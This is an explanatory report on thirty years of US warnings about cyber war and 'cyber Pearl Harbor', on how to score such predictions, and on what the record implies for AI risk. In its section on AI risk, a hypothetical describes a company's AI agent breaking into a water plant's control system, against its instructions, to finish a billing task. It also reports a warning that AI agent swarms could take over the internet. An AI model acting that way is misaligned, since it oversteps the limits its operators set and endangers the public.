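# Predictions of cyber war and cyber catastrophe: how the fear grew, why it lasted, and what it says about AI risk

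## What was feared, and how to tell whether a prediction failed

Cyber war is war fought by attacking computers, with effects comparable to those of armed force. Since the early 1990s, American officials, security companies and outside experts have warned that it is coming, often comparing it to the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Some warnings concern war between states, while others concern terrorists, criminals or accidents. All of them concern what this report calls a cyber catastrophe, a computer attack or failure that causes mass death, lasting loss of essential services or economic collapse.

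Nothing of that size had happened by December 2026, but attacks on computers have become routine and expensive. People can therefore look at the same thirty years and disagree about whether the warnings were wrong, early or only overstated. The answer matters to anyone deciding how seriously to take the AI executives who have begun to warn of a catastrophe within months.

### How a computer attack works

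A successful attack needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter from 2009, explains these using the analogy of a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is an easily picked lock. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is much easier if it is in a Washington office than on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does after opening the drawer, such as destroying or altering the papers.

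In a computer attack, the vulnerability is usually a mistake in the software, but it can also be a careless setting or an employee whom the attacker can trick or blackmail. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it publishes a correction called a patch. Owners often install patches late, sometimes with good reason, since a patch can stop another program from working. Attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime. They also keep secret the flaws they know about that the maker has not found. Security specialists call these zero-days because the defender has had zero days to prepare.

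Access varies even more. Anyone on the internet can reach a public website, but a fighter aircraft's electronics are not on the internet and do not run commercial software, so an attacker may need a spy or a bribed supplier to plant something by hand. The National Academies expected a country's most sensitive systems to be similarly hard targets, but warned that governments under cost pressure make dumb mistakes and connect things they should not.

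The payload then steals, disrupts or destroys. The cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin reserves the word "attack" for actions that make a system unavailable or untrustworthy, and uses "cyberexploitation" for quietly taking information. A virus that searches every infected machine for files containing a credit card number and emails them to its author is an example of cyberexploitation. Both begin with a flaw and a way in and differ only in the payload, so a victim who finds an intruder may not know which is under way. The National Academies thought this ambiguity could lead governments to make bad decisions.

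Three more terms come up often. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help, whereas a virus has to attach itself to an existing file or program. According to the engineers' association IEEE, a single worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes if conditions favour it. Ransomware scrambles the victim's data, and the attacker demands money to restore it (CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, lists it under "cryptomalware"). An industrial control system is a set of computers that monitors or runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) places such systems in a broader class of programmable devices that interact with the physical environment. Much of the fear centres on industrial control systems because, through them, a change in software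 can burst a pipe or cause a blackout.

The National Academies' comparison of computer attacks with bombs and missiles leaves open how much damage a computer attack could do. The direct effects can often be reversed quickly, since the owner can restore software from copies, while a bombed building takes months to rebuild. But the indirect effects usually matter more. Attackers disable a computer to affect whatever it controls, and restoring the software does not repair a wrecked turbine. The outcome is also hard to predict because small details of configuration can change it, so neither attackers nor defenders can be sure whether an attack would cause a catastrophe.

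### One intrusion, several names

The same break-in can serve very different purposes. For example, an intruder might get into a water company's network through an unpatched flaw in its remote-work software, and from there reach the system that controls chlorine dosing. Copying the plant's drawings and leaving is spying. Scrambling the customer accounts and demanding a million dollars is crime, specifically ransomware. Altering the settings until the pumps break is sabotage. If a political group poisons the water and announces it to frighten the government into changing a policy, that is cyberterrorism. If a foreign army poisons the water in a dozen cities on the morning of an invasion, killing as many people as an air raid would, most people would call it cyber war.

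So the names depend on who acted, why, and how much harm they did, and an investigator may not know any of these for a long time. The hacking group Volt Typhoon has been inside the networks of American water, energy, transport and communications infrastructure for more than five years, according to 72news.ru's *Состояние Хуанга выросло на 33 млрд долларов после возвращения в Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report relaying an article from the news site Axios. That presence is consistent with both spying and preparing for sabotage.

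The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave a fairly standard definition of cyberterrorism to a committee of Congress in *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism* (2000). It covers unlawful attacks on computers, or threats of them, meant to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. The attack must also lead to violence against people or property, or at least do enough harm to generate fear. The definition expressly excludes attacks that disrupt nonessential services or amount to a costly nuisance.

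Cyber war has no agreed definition. Some writers count any case of a state breaking into another state's networks to cause damage or disruption, and by that standard cyber war has been going on for years. A stricter definition requires effects comparable to armed force. It fits the warnings better, because they used images of air raids and mass murder.

### Three claims that the warnings ran together

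A typical warning contained up to three claims: that attacks would be common, that they would be costly, and that one of them would be catastrophic. These claims are independent. A country can suffer a million petty thefts without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could in principle happen with no smaller attacks before it.

Denning was unusually careful to separate how often attacks happened, how much they cost and whether they could be catastrophic. Spies, thieves, vandals and thrill-seekers were constantly breaking into computers. She cited estimates that the ILOVEYOU virus, then only weeks old, had hit tens of millions of users and done billions of dollars of damage, and that floods of junk traffic against Yahoo, CNN, eBay and other sites in February 2000 had cost over a billion dollars. But no attack she knew of had injured anybody, and for the time being, she wrote, "the truck bomb poses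 a much greater threat than the logic bomb." Hackers had the skill to do serious harm but generally didn't want to, and the terrorists who did want to seemed to lack the skill.

The first two claims came true. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article from November 2026, reports that the number of attacks was already at a record level, and lists among the year's crimes the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest heist in history. The third had not come true when that article appeared, but evidence for the first two is easily mistaken for evidence of it.

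In November 2026, failures struck Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within about two weeks. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Skinner (2026) reported for Newsweek that the outages were feeding fears of "doomsday" scenarios, but that officials had no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious. On the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life, which is a claim about frequency. According to 72news.ru, the Axios article also presented the outages as a mild foretaste of what was coming. That is a claim about size, and a run of unconnected breakdowns is very weak evidence for it. More attacks do raise the chance of a huge one if the sizes of attacks follow a stable pattern that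 extends that far, but showing that they do takes more than a count of incidents.

### When has a prediction failed?

Scoring a prediction requires knowing the predicted event, the deadline, and the amount of harm expected, measured in deaths, physical destruction or money. Most of the famous warnings lack at least one of these.

Writers have used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" to mean different things. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) collects these meanings. Leon Panetta, the former US defence secretary, meant an attack that destroys property, kills people and paralyses the country. Others have meant a weaker power's computer attack timed to accompany a conventional one, the complacency that precedes a disaster, or even everyday intrusions. Straub separates the attacker's goal (to break the victim's will to fight), the event (large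 and surprising) and the impact (a public that recognises the threat and demands action), because an attack may resemble Pearl Harbor in one respect and not in the others. Whether the prediction has come true depends on the definition used. A director of the National Security Agency applied the phrase to North Korea's hack of the film company Sony, which was an attempt to suppress a film. The prediction came true long ago if that hack counts, but it has not yet come true by Panetta's definition.

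Vagueness about harm also makes a prediction hard to test. In *The Day After 2*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) discusses an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies are rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet connections or even power and water, which they expect within six to twelve months. Lawson uses the term "cyber-doom scenario" for hypothetical stories in which a computer attack brings a society down. He regards this one as a thirty-year-old script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, Washington will act only afterwards, and the press treats serious people's worry as evidence that the worry is justified. He may well be right about the genre, but this prediction is better than most because it names an event and its window closes in October 2027. However, it doesn't specify how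 severe the disruption must be. An afternoon without online banking would fit the description, and so would a month without water, so the threshold should be set before the deadline.

Some dated warnings are also harder to check because they concern what could happen, not what will. Antena 3 describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. A year without a takeover would not refute him, because the swarm might have been able to do it and never tried. Only a test of the capability could show whether he was right.

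A forecast stated as a probability is not necessarily wrong if the event does not happen. 72news.ru reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates manages its money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an attack that undermines the economy within the next year. By that estimate, a year without such an attack is the more likely outcome, so one quiet year would be only weak evidence against it. If a sceptic put the chance at 2 per cent, one quiet year would shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of about 1.5 in the sceptic's favour (0.98 divided by 0.67). If Bridgewater renewed the same forecast for five years and all five were quiet, the factor would be about 7, enough to cast doubt on the fund's forecast.

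A warning with no date, such as "It is a matter of when, not if", can come true but cannot fail, because it is compatible with any number of quiet years. Denning's own forecast that political violence by purely electronic means was "likely to be at least a few years into the future" set no latest date. An attack in 2001 would have counted against it, but no number of years without one could have.

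An undated warning can be correct even if the event has not happened yet. A geologist who says that a large earthquake will one day strike a certain fault is probably right, and a quiet decade cannot refute the claim. How much the quiet years count against a warning depends on how likely the event was supposed to be. If the chance of a cyber catastrophe had been 10 per cent every year, the probability of thirty quiet years in a row would have been about 4 per cent, so the record would count heavily against that estimate. At 1 per cent a year, the probability would have been about 74 per cent, so the record would be almost uninformative. This calculation assumes a constant risk, which most of those who gave warnings would reject because they thought the danger was growing. It also ignores the prevention paradox, in which a warning leads people to avert a disaster and afterwards looks like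 a false alarm.

A prediction with a date, by contrast, is false if the deadline passes without the stated event at the stated scale, even if the event happens ten years later. The underlying worry may still be reasonable, but the failed prediction counts against the forecaster's record.

### Three kinds of AI risk

The phrase "AI risk" covers at least three things: people using AI to attack computers, an AI system acting against its operators' wishes (which researchers call loss of control in the extreme case), and human extinction. The cyber record is more useful for understanding some of these than others.

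In the water company's case, the first risk is that a criminal orders an AI agent to break in and scramble the accounts. The second is that the company's own agent, while working on the billing records, breaks into the control system because that would help it finish the job, even though its instructions forbid this. In the second case, there is no human attacker to deter or arrest.

Security specialists tend to stress the first risk and to be impatient with the rest. Experts cited by Antena 3 worry less about an all-powerful autonomous agent, or an event that ends humanity, than about states and criminal groups that already use AI to strengthen their attacks. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the situation is not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He and many others in the field complain that AI leaders' talk of theoretical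 catastrophes distracts from that situation.

Extinction, unlike the other two, is an outcome rather than a cause. Loss of control or the misuse of AI to make weapons might lead to it, but experts disagree sharply about whether either route is plausible. A forecast of extinction by a given date can be shown to be wrong when the date passes, but nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Any record of such forecasts will therefore contain only failures and forecasts whose dates are still to come.

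## How the fear grew in the United States government, 1976 to 2012

In the 1970s, American officials worried about jammed missiles, and in the 1980s about stolen secrets. The idea that a computer attack could cripple the whole country took hold in Washington only in the 1990s, but by 2012 a defence secretary was comparing such an attack to 9/11. Many of the steps in between followed the discovery of a real weakness in computer systems. No known attack had done damage on anything like the feared scale, so officials had to infer the catastrophe from those weaknesses.

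### Jammed missiles and stolen secrets

Rona, an engineer at Boeing, used the phrase "information war" in a report for the Pentagon, *Weapon Systems and Information War* (1976). He observed that weapons had become so accurate that they would almost certainly destroy any target a crew could aim at, so the defender's best hope was to spoil the aim. A missile depends on messages from radars, navigation beacons and commanders, and an enemy who jams or falsifies those messages can defeat it without hitting it. Rona's simplest example was jamming the link that guides an anti-aircraft missile in its last moments. His most ambitious was "misimprinting", which meant feeding an adversary plausible but misleading signals until the adversary learned the wrong way to make decisions.

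All of this concerned armed forces, not power stations or banks. Rona's worked examples were nuclear missiles, submarines and air combat, and he advised weapon designers to give each important weapon several independent ways of doing its job. Boeing marked the report proprietary, and the report is hard to connect with any particular office or budget.

Histories of the subject usually turn next to *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, Reagan interrupted a meeting about missiles to retell the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey answered a week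 later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

The film was better informed than Reagan can have known, because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force. Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could get into the rest. He told the writers that NORAD's real computer was supposed to be closed to outside callers, but some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a line open. Ware also sat on an advisory board of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, so he knew how American spies got into Soviet and Chinese systems and could guess what their opponents might do in return.

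In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to a presidential directive fifteen months later. A CIA file makes the connection less certain. According to a routing note on an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications directive. The group first met on 29 August 1983 and worked from an NSA draft. The note doesn't mention a film. Its writer worried that adding computers to the old policy greatly widened its scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. Reagan's question may well have prompted the group, which met within three months of it. But Congress was working on the same problem. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology finished its own report, *Computer and Communications Security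 and Privacy* (1984), five months before Reagan signed the directive. Congress's auditors judged in the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive broadly followed the subcommittee's recommendations.

The directive is the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually called NSDD-145. It was about spying, and warned that computers and telephone systems were highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access, that foreign nations already exploited this extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too. The public version, which has at least one paragraph censored, doesn't mention an attack that brings down the country. Reagan created a steering group of cabinet members with a working committee beneath it, and made the director of the NSA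 "national manager" for the security of these systems.

Kaplan writes that this put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the United States, but the text does not go that far. The government was only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without permission. Still, many in Congress disliked giving a spy agency any domestic role. In October 1986 the steering group issued a *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which made the policy seem even broader. Congress responded by passing the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave a civilian agency responsibility for most unclassified government computers. The subject was not a major political issue again for years.

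### The Morris worm and a doubtful number

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, then a network for researchers. It got into machines in four ways. It exploited a mail program feature that let remote users send commands, and a flaw in a program that looked up people's names. It also guessed passwords and used "trusted hosts", a feature that let users move between certain computers without typing a password. Once inside, it kept copying itself until the machine slowed or stopped.

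The GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) is the most careful official account of the worm. The worm had spread to most of the country's big research centres by the morning after it appeared, and university experts had removed it from most sites within two days. It destroyed no files, stole no data, and never reached classified or operational military systems.

Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. According to the GAO, that figure apparently came from an estimate that the worm had hit 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody then applied the same percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. But the worm attacked only certain makes of machine, and other sites did not own them in the same proportion. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between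 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower end of that cost range is doubtful, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000.

The weakness was clear. More than a month after the worm, several suppliers had reportedly still not sent out patches for the holes it used. In one of the break-ins that followed, the owner had received the patch but not installed it. Experts told the GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, or alter them without anyone noticing for weeks. That inference was sound, since the worm already had access and lacked only destructive code, but erasing files at universities would have fallen far short of a cyber catastrophe. The official response was proportionate. Agencies set up emergency response centres, and the GAO asked the president's science adviser to create a group to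 coordinate security across the internet.

### Pearl Harbor comes to Congress

On 27 June 1991, the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned a House subcommittee of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", an image that would dominate the debate for the next twenty years. That year he also published a novel, *Terminal Compromise*, about a terrorist attack on the United States by computer. The White House formed a task force on critical infrastructure five years later. A promotional blurb in one of Schwartau's later books credits his testimony for this, but several other events before the task force explain it better, and Schwartau himself complained in 1996 that people had not taken some of his ideas seriously.

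Military thinkers were meanwhile studying the Gulf War, in which American forces had blinded the Iraqi command and cut its communications. The Pentagon issued a classified directive on information warfare in December 1992. The next year John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two analysts at RAND, published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" Despite its title, the essay was largely about armies. By cyberwar they meant fighting with better information than the enemy has and disrupting the systems he uses to understand his own position. One of their models was the Mongol cavalry, which usually knew where its opponents were while they knew little about it. They used "netwar" for struggles over what whole societies believe. The essay's title became better known than this distinction. Reid's dissertation on attitudes to cyber conflict, *The Birth of a Domain*, opens with the title as its first example of fear.

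RAND did much to shift concern from attacks on the battlefield to attacks on the United States itself. In 1996 Roger Molander and two colleagues published the results of exercises in which officials and executives had to agree on advice for the president during a fictional Persian Gulf crisis that included computer attacks on the United States. They had adapted the format, called "The Day After", from exercises about nuclear weapons. The players found it hard to tell who was attacking, or whether an attack had begun, and concluded that the American homeland was no longer a sanctuary. Exercises like this are good at revealing confusion about who should decide what, but they can't show whether the attacks would work, because the scenario's writers decide that in advance.

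In 1994 an actual intrusion seemed to provide harder evidence. Air Force staff found a program that captured passwords on a computer at Rome Laboratory, a research centre in New York state, and watched the intruders for weeks. When one of them copied data from a NASA centre to a machine in Latvia, investigators assumed that somebody in eastern Europe was after sensitive information. In fact the intruders were two young Britons who were using the Latvian machine as an intermediate stop. One was 16, and a court later fined him £1,200. George Smith, who wrote about computer viruses, described the case in his 1998 article *An Electronic Pearl Harbor? Not Likely*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and thought the pair had accomplished very little.

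The GAO's 1996 report on the case popularized the estimate that hackers might have attacked Pentagon computers 250,000 times in the previous year. Smith explained that the Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 incident reports. It believed that victims reported only one incident in 500 (0.2 per cent), so it multiplied 500 by 500. If it had assumed that victims reported 2 per cent, the answer would have been 25,000. The investigator who led the Rome case called the 250,000 figure bogus, because some of the incidents behind it were users' own mistakes or harmless queries. The error is much the same as with the Morris worm, where people used a guessed ratio to turn a small count into a large number, then repeated the number without mentioning the guess.

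Senator Sam Nunn repeated the claim, saying that the Pentagon's systems came under attack about 250,000 times a year and that more than half of the attempts succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*. In June 1996 the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations admitted in *Security in Cyberspace* that there was little data for a reliable assessment of the threat. In the next paragraph they called what was known of the potential threat "extremely disturbing" because, they said, technology offered so many people so many ways to cause disruption.

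Soon afterwards, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended more than 50 actions and spending of about $3 billion on them over five years. Government Executive (1997) reported that the task force had warned of "an electronic Pearl Harbor". By then Bill Clinton had set up a commission under Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, to study eight kinds of critical infrastructure, including power, water, banking and telecommunications. The commission grew out of the government's review of vulnerable sites after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but it came to focus on computers. In October 1997 it reported that it had found no sign of an impending attack that could disable the country's infrastructure, but that the vulnerabilities were growing. Clinton acted on the second finding in May 1998, when he signed PDD-63, a directive that set up new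 offices to protect critical infrastructure and put a national coordinator, Richard Clarke, in charge of the effort.

### An exercise, some teenagers and a spy

In June 1997, while the Marsh Commission was at work, the Pentagon ran a test called Eligible Receiver. A team of 30 to 35 people, drawn largely from the NSA, played an enemy. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech a year later that the team had not been allowed to turn off the nation's power, but "we made them prove that they knew how to do it."

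By later accounts, the team in the exercise broke into actual military networks with tools that anyone could download, which was a serious finding. The attacks on the electricity supply and the emergency number 911 took place only on paper. In the 911 plan, the attackers would email as many people as possible to say that the service had failed, so that people would overload it by calling to check. Smith pointed out that people would expect to hear of such a failure on television, that many internet users were used to hoaxes, and that a large share of the people who relied on 911 had no email. The Pentagon refused to publish its evidence about the power grid, so outsiders could not check Hamre's claim.

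In February 1998, as American forces prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into military computers. Some officials suspected Baghdad, and Hamre announced that the Pentagon appeared to be under attack. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to two teenagers in northern California and an Israeli teenager who had helped them. The Pentagon nevertheless set up a joint task force to defend its networks later that year.

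There is a respectable argument for that response, absurd as it may look. If schoolboys could get in, a foreign army certainly could. The argument holds for access but is much weaker for damage, because, as Smith argued, an intruder who wants to corrupt a supply database unnoticed has to know how the system works and how people use it. The teenagers had gained access without showing that an intruder could stop a war.

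Congress heard a more frightening version in May 1998, when seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a Senate committee that they could make the whole internet unusable for a couple of days with thirty minutes' work. They said they had reported the problem to the proper authorities, who had not fixed it. In 1998, losing the internet for that long would have been a nuisance to most Americans. The group and the computer scientist Peter Neumann also described the security of many commercial products as abysmal, and blamed the fact that software makers were not liable for their mistakes. That testimony was less dramatic but has held up better. The hearing's opening statement had already invoked Pearl Harbor, and Neumann said that it might take an event on the scale of Chernobyl to make people pay attention. At a later Senate hearing, a speaker quoted Neumann's remark and then said that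 the country could not wait for "such an electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City".

In the most serious intrusion of the decade, which began in about 1996, hackers quietly copied large numbers of files from the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy and several universities. Investigators named the case Moonlight Maze and followed the trail to Russia. The hackers broke nothing, so the case looked nothing like Pearl Harbor, but in September 1999 Newsweek reported it under the headline "We're in the Middle of a Cyberwar". Six months later the House Committee on Government Reform held a hearing on whether the country was prepared for one. By this report's definitions Moonlight Maze was spying, and Warner, in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence*, thinks much of what people call cyber is really intelligence work done with new tools. But, as with Volt Typhoon, the same access would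 also have allowed sabotage.

### Smith's dissent

Smith published his article in the autumn of 1998, when official alarm was near its first peak. He thought the evidence for the threat included jokes and hoaxes. In 1996 an FBI magazine sent to 55,000 law enforcement professionals described several computer viruses that came from a magazine's April Fool's column. A government commission whose members included former heads of intelligence agencies repeated a hoax about an email called "Penpal Greetings" that would supposedly wipe the reader's hard drive and forward itself to everyone in the reader's address book.

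He also argued that viruses make bad weapons. Programmers can't anticipate every system a virus will meet, and mistakes in the code often stop it from working. A virus that spreads freely may infect the side that released it, and one that does anything dramatic gets noticed and removed. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target to aim a virus precisely, which probably means recruiting an insider, who could more easily smash the machine with a hammer.

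Parts of Smith's argument dated quickly. The ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 did forward itself to everyone in its victims' address books, although they first had to open an attachment. Smith doubted that a military could hire and motivate good virus writers, but within fifteen years the Pentagon had thousands of people in cyber attack teams. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and came to light in 2010, showed that a state could build a precise weapon out of software. But building it took an enormous amount of intelligence about one building, which supports Smith's point about how much an attacker needs to know.

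Smith thought that much of the government and industry practised security half-heartedly, and that an organisation unwilling to take it seriously should stay off the internet. But he didn't accept that bad security would lead to national ruin, and he objected to letting the people who sold security assess the threat. He wanted an independent body with no financial ties to the security industry to do that and publish its findings.

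### From the World Trade Center to the "cyber Pearl Harbor"

After the attacks of September 2001, Kaplan writes, few people cared about hypothetical cyber wars while the country was fighting real wars. Work continued in secret, mostly on how to attack. A meeting in May 2007 revived the fear. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, went to the Oval Office to ask George W. Bush to approve computer operations against insurgents in Iraq. After Bush approved them, McConnell turned to what an enemy could do to the United States. If the 9/11 hijackers had instead wrecked the data of a single large bank, he said, the economic damage would have been far greater. Bush asked the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, whether that was true, and Paulson said it was.

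Most of the details come from books published years later. Kaplan writes that Bush demanded a solution within thirty days, while Clarke writes that he asked for a plan "soon, real soon". Both say the conversation led to NSPD-54, a directive that Bush signed on 8 January 2008. It launched a large programme, mainly to detect and block intrusions into the government's own networks.

Kaplan and Clarke disagree widely about the cost. Kaplan reports a request for $18 billion over five years, and Clarke gives a figure of $50 billion. The trade press reported a request of $3.6 billion for 2011. Five years at that rate would come to $18 billion, which supports Kaplan's figure but doesn't settle the matter, since spending may have varied from year to year and some of it may have been secret. On either figure, McConnell's few minutes with Bush led to a plan costing several times what the Defense Science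 Board had asked for a decade earlier.

In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, created Cyber Command, a military headquarters for fighting on computer networks. By Kaplan's figures, its annual budget grew from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in three years, and its attack teams from 900 people to 4,000. Clarke, by then out of government, published *Cyber War* with Robert Knake in 2010. In its best-known passage, an attack blacks out the country, sets refineries on fire, releases clouds of poison gas, derails trains and kills thousands of people within about fifteen minutes. Each of these events has some technical basis, since computers do control refineries and trains, but the passage gives no reason to think that anyone could make them all happen at once.

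In February 2011, Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said that "the next Pearl Harbor could very well be a cyber attack", a line quoted by Reid. In October 2012, as defence secretary, he told business executives that a cyber attack by a state or an extremist group could be as destructive as 9/11, and warned of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor", as Richelson recounts in *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security*. In the same speech he asked Congress to pass a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, after one had failed in the Senate two months earlier. Congress did not, and in February 2013 Barack Obama issued an executive order that asked companies to adopt security standards voluntarily.

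### Why the fear took this shape

Cameron Ross, an intelligence officer in the US Space Force, argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2023 that the idea of a crippling surprise computer attack is based more on prediction than on history. Ross gives three causes for the idea. Early cyber efforts focused on strategic operations, roughly those meant to decide a war directly rather than help troops on the battlefield. Advocates of better security used doomsday scenarios to get attention. The threat also fit easily into the stories that American officials already told about national security.

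The documents best support the point about existing stories. In 1984, with the Cold War still on, the drafters of NSDD-145 wrote mostly about hostile intelligence services. After the Oklahoma City bombing, senators talked about terrorists. After 2001, McConnell and Panetta talked about the World Trade Center. The weaknesses changed much less than the enemy did, and complaints about badly made commercial software appear in both 1989 and 1998. Cyber Command even sought comparisons. *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014), a collection written to help it think, begins with three chapters on surprise attack. But the comparisons did not always add to the fear. The editors observed that the attack on Pearl Harbor came when relations with Japan were at their worst, rather than out of nowhere, and that bombing cities had mostly failed to achieve what its advocates promised.

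Advocates also used doomsday scenarios. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson called this a key tactic. His description fits Schwartau, the Defense Science Board, McConnell and Panetta, but not the GAO's sober 1989 report. The scenarios did not reliably lead to action. Schwartau's testimony produced no new office at the time, and Panetta didn't get his law. The Pentagon's 1998 task force followed an exercise and an intrusion. The main exception was McConnell, who presented his scenario privately to the president, who had the power to sign the order.

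The evidence for the influence of strategic operations is more mixed. Rona wrote about nuclear war, and RAND borrowed a nuclear exercise, but Arquilla and Ronfeldt wrote mainly about the battlefield, and Reagan's directive was about secrets. The record somewhat better fits the idea that officials feared the kinds of attack their own side could carry out. Ware knew how the NSA got into foreign networks, the attackers in Eligible Receiver came largely from the NSA, and McConnell had just asked permission to attack another target. Such knowledge is reasonable evidence that an attack is possible, but a poor guide to how likely it is, because an enemy may have less skill or no wish to try.

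The fear also had two more ordinary causes. The first was that the country was coming to depend on computers. According to the GAO, a network database listed about 200 internet host machines in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. By 2012 almost every business was online. A careful official would have grown more worried over those years even if nobody had mentioned Pearl Harbor. The second was that officials did not remember earlier episodes, and people who have never seen a false alarm are likely to mistake one for a real threat. Kaplan says that senior officials in the Clinton years were shocked by the threat partly because they did not remember NSDD-145, if they had ever heard of it. When Smith asked the Pentagon in 1998 to compare the teenagers' intrusions with the Rome Laboratory case, it declined because none of the top officials then dealing with the issue had held the same post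 in 1994.

### What the documents cannot show about motive

Some evidence could be used to argue that officials and contractors invented the danger for money or power. The Defense Science Board's report recommended $580 million for research in the private sector, and one of its primary authors was an executive vice president of SAIC, a company that sold computer security and advice on information warfare. The NSA wrote the first draft of a directive that enlarged its own role.

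But the same facts fit sincere belief just as well. Somebody who thinks the country is in danger may well go to work in security and then recommend spending on it. Smith, who raised the conflict of interest at SAIC, also noted that most people who knew the subject either worked for the government or sold security products. If nearly all the experts have an interest in the answer, we can't use that interest to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a refusal to publish protects a real capability or an exaggerated one.

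The private conversations in this history are some evidence that Vessey and McConnell were sincere. Vessey told Reagan that the problem was worse than he thought, and McConnell frightened Bush in the Oval Office. Better evidence of bad faith would be an official who sounded the alarm in public but dismissed it in private. However, officials also use private meetings with the president to seek funding.

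## Who repeated the warnings, and how slowly views changed

Several researchers have studied speeches and newspapers to trace who repeated the warnings, though people's motives for doing so are hard to establish. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the comparison with Pearl Harbor from its first appearance in 1991 until just before the 2016 US presidential election. They found that throughout those 25 years it mostly meant a computer attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the comparison, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The warnings were often vague about who might attack and often came without evidence.

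The phrase's stable meaning helps in scoring the predictions. Straub found people using it for anything from a surprise attack to everyday intrusions, but most speakers apparently meant what Panetta meant, so a stolen database doesn't make the usual warning from 2005 correct. The finding about evidence is more limited, because officials often say that the proof is secret, and a study of public statements can show only that they didn't publish it.

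### Newspapers and officials

In *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (2008), Maura Conway, who studies terrorism at Dublin City University, argues that the American media helped to create the threat of cyberterrorism as well as reporting it. She searched an archive of major world newspapers for the years 1994 to 2004 and found 105 mentions of the Pearl Harbor comparison, or about ten a year across all the newspapers. Conway calls this frequency startling, but a regular reader of any one newspaper could easily have missed the comparison. Of the 105 mentions, 68 used "electronic Pearl Harbor", 35 used "digital" and only 2 used "cyber", so "cyber Pearl Harbor", now the standard wording, is fairly recent.

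Her account of how one scare spread is more persuasive. Mentions of cyberterrorism in the New York Times and the Washington Post doubled after September 2001. In May 2002 Newsweek ran a headline calling Islamic cyberterror a matter of when, not if. In late June Roger Cressey, chief of staff of the president's board on critical infrastructure, said almost the same thing about an attack by al-Qaeda, and added that the group had spent more time mapping American weaknesses in cyberspace than officials had thought. Within two days Reuters, the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the International Herald Tribune had run stories about it, the last two by the same reporter.

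Conway, drawing on the political scientist Ralf Bendrath, describes a circle in which newspapers dramatised intelligence estimates, politicians quoted the newspapers, and other outlets then reported what the politicians said. Readers might have mistaken this repetition for independent confirmation. But an official's remark prompted the June stories, which fits Lawson and Middleton's view that the press followed officials' lead.

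Not every official repeated the warnings. In June 2001, as Conway notes, Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA told a congressional committee that foreign governments would remain a greater threat than terrorists to American computers for another five to ten years. He said terrorists wanted to be sure that an attack would succeed, and explosives already worked well for them. But he added that a terrorist group might surprise everyone within six months.

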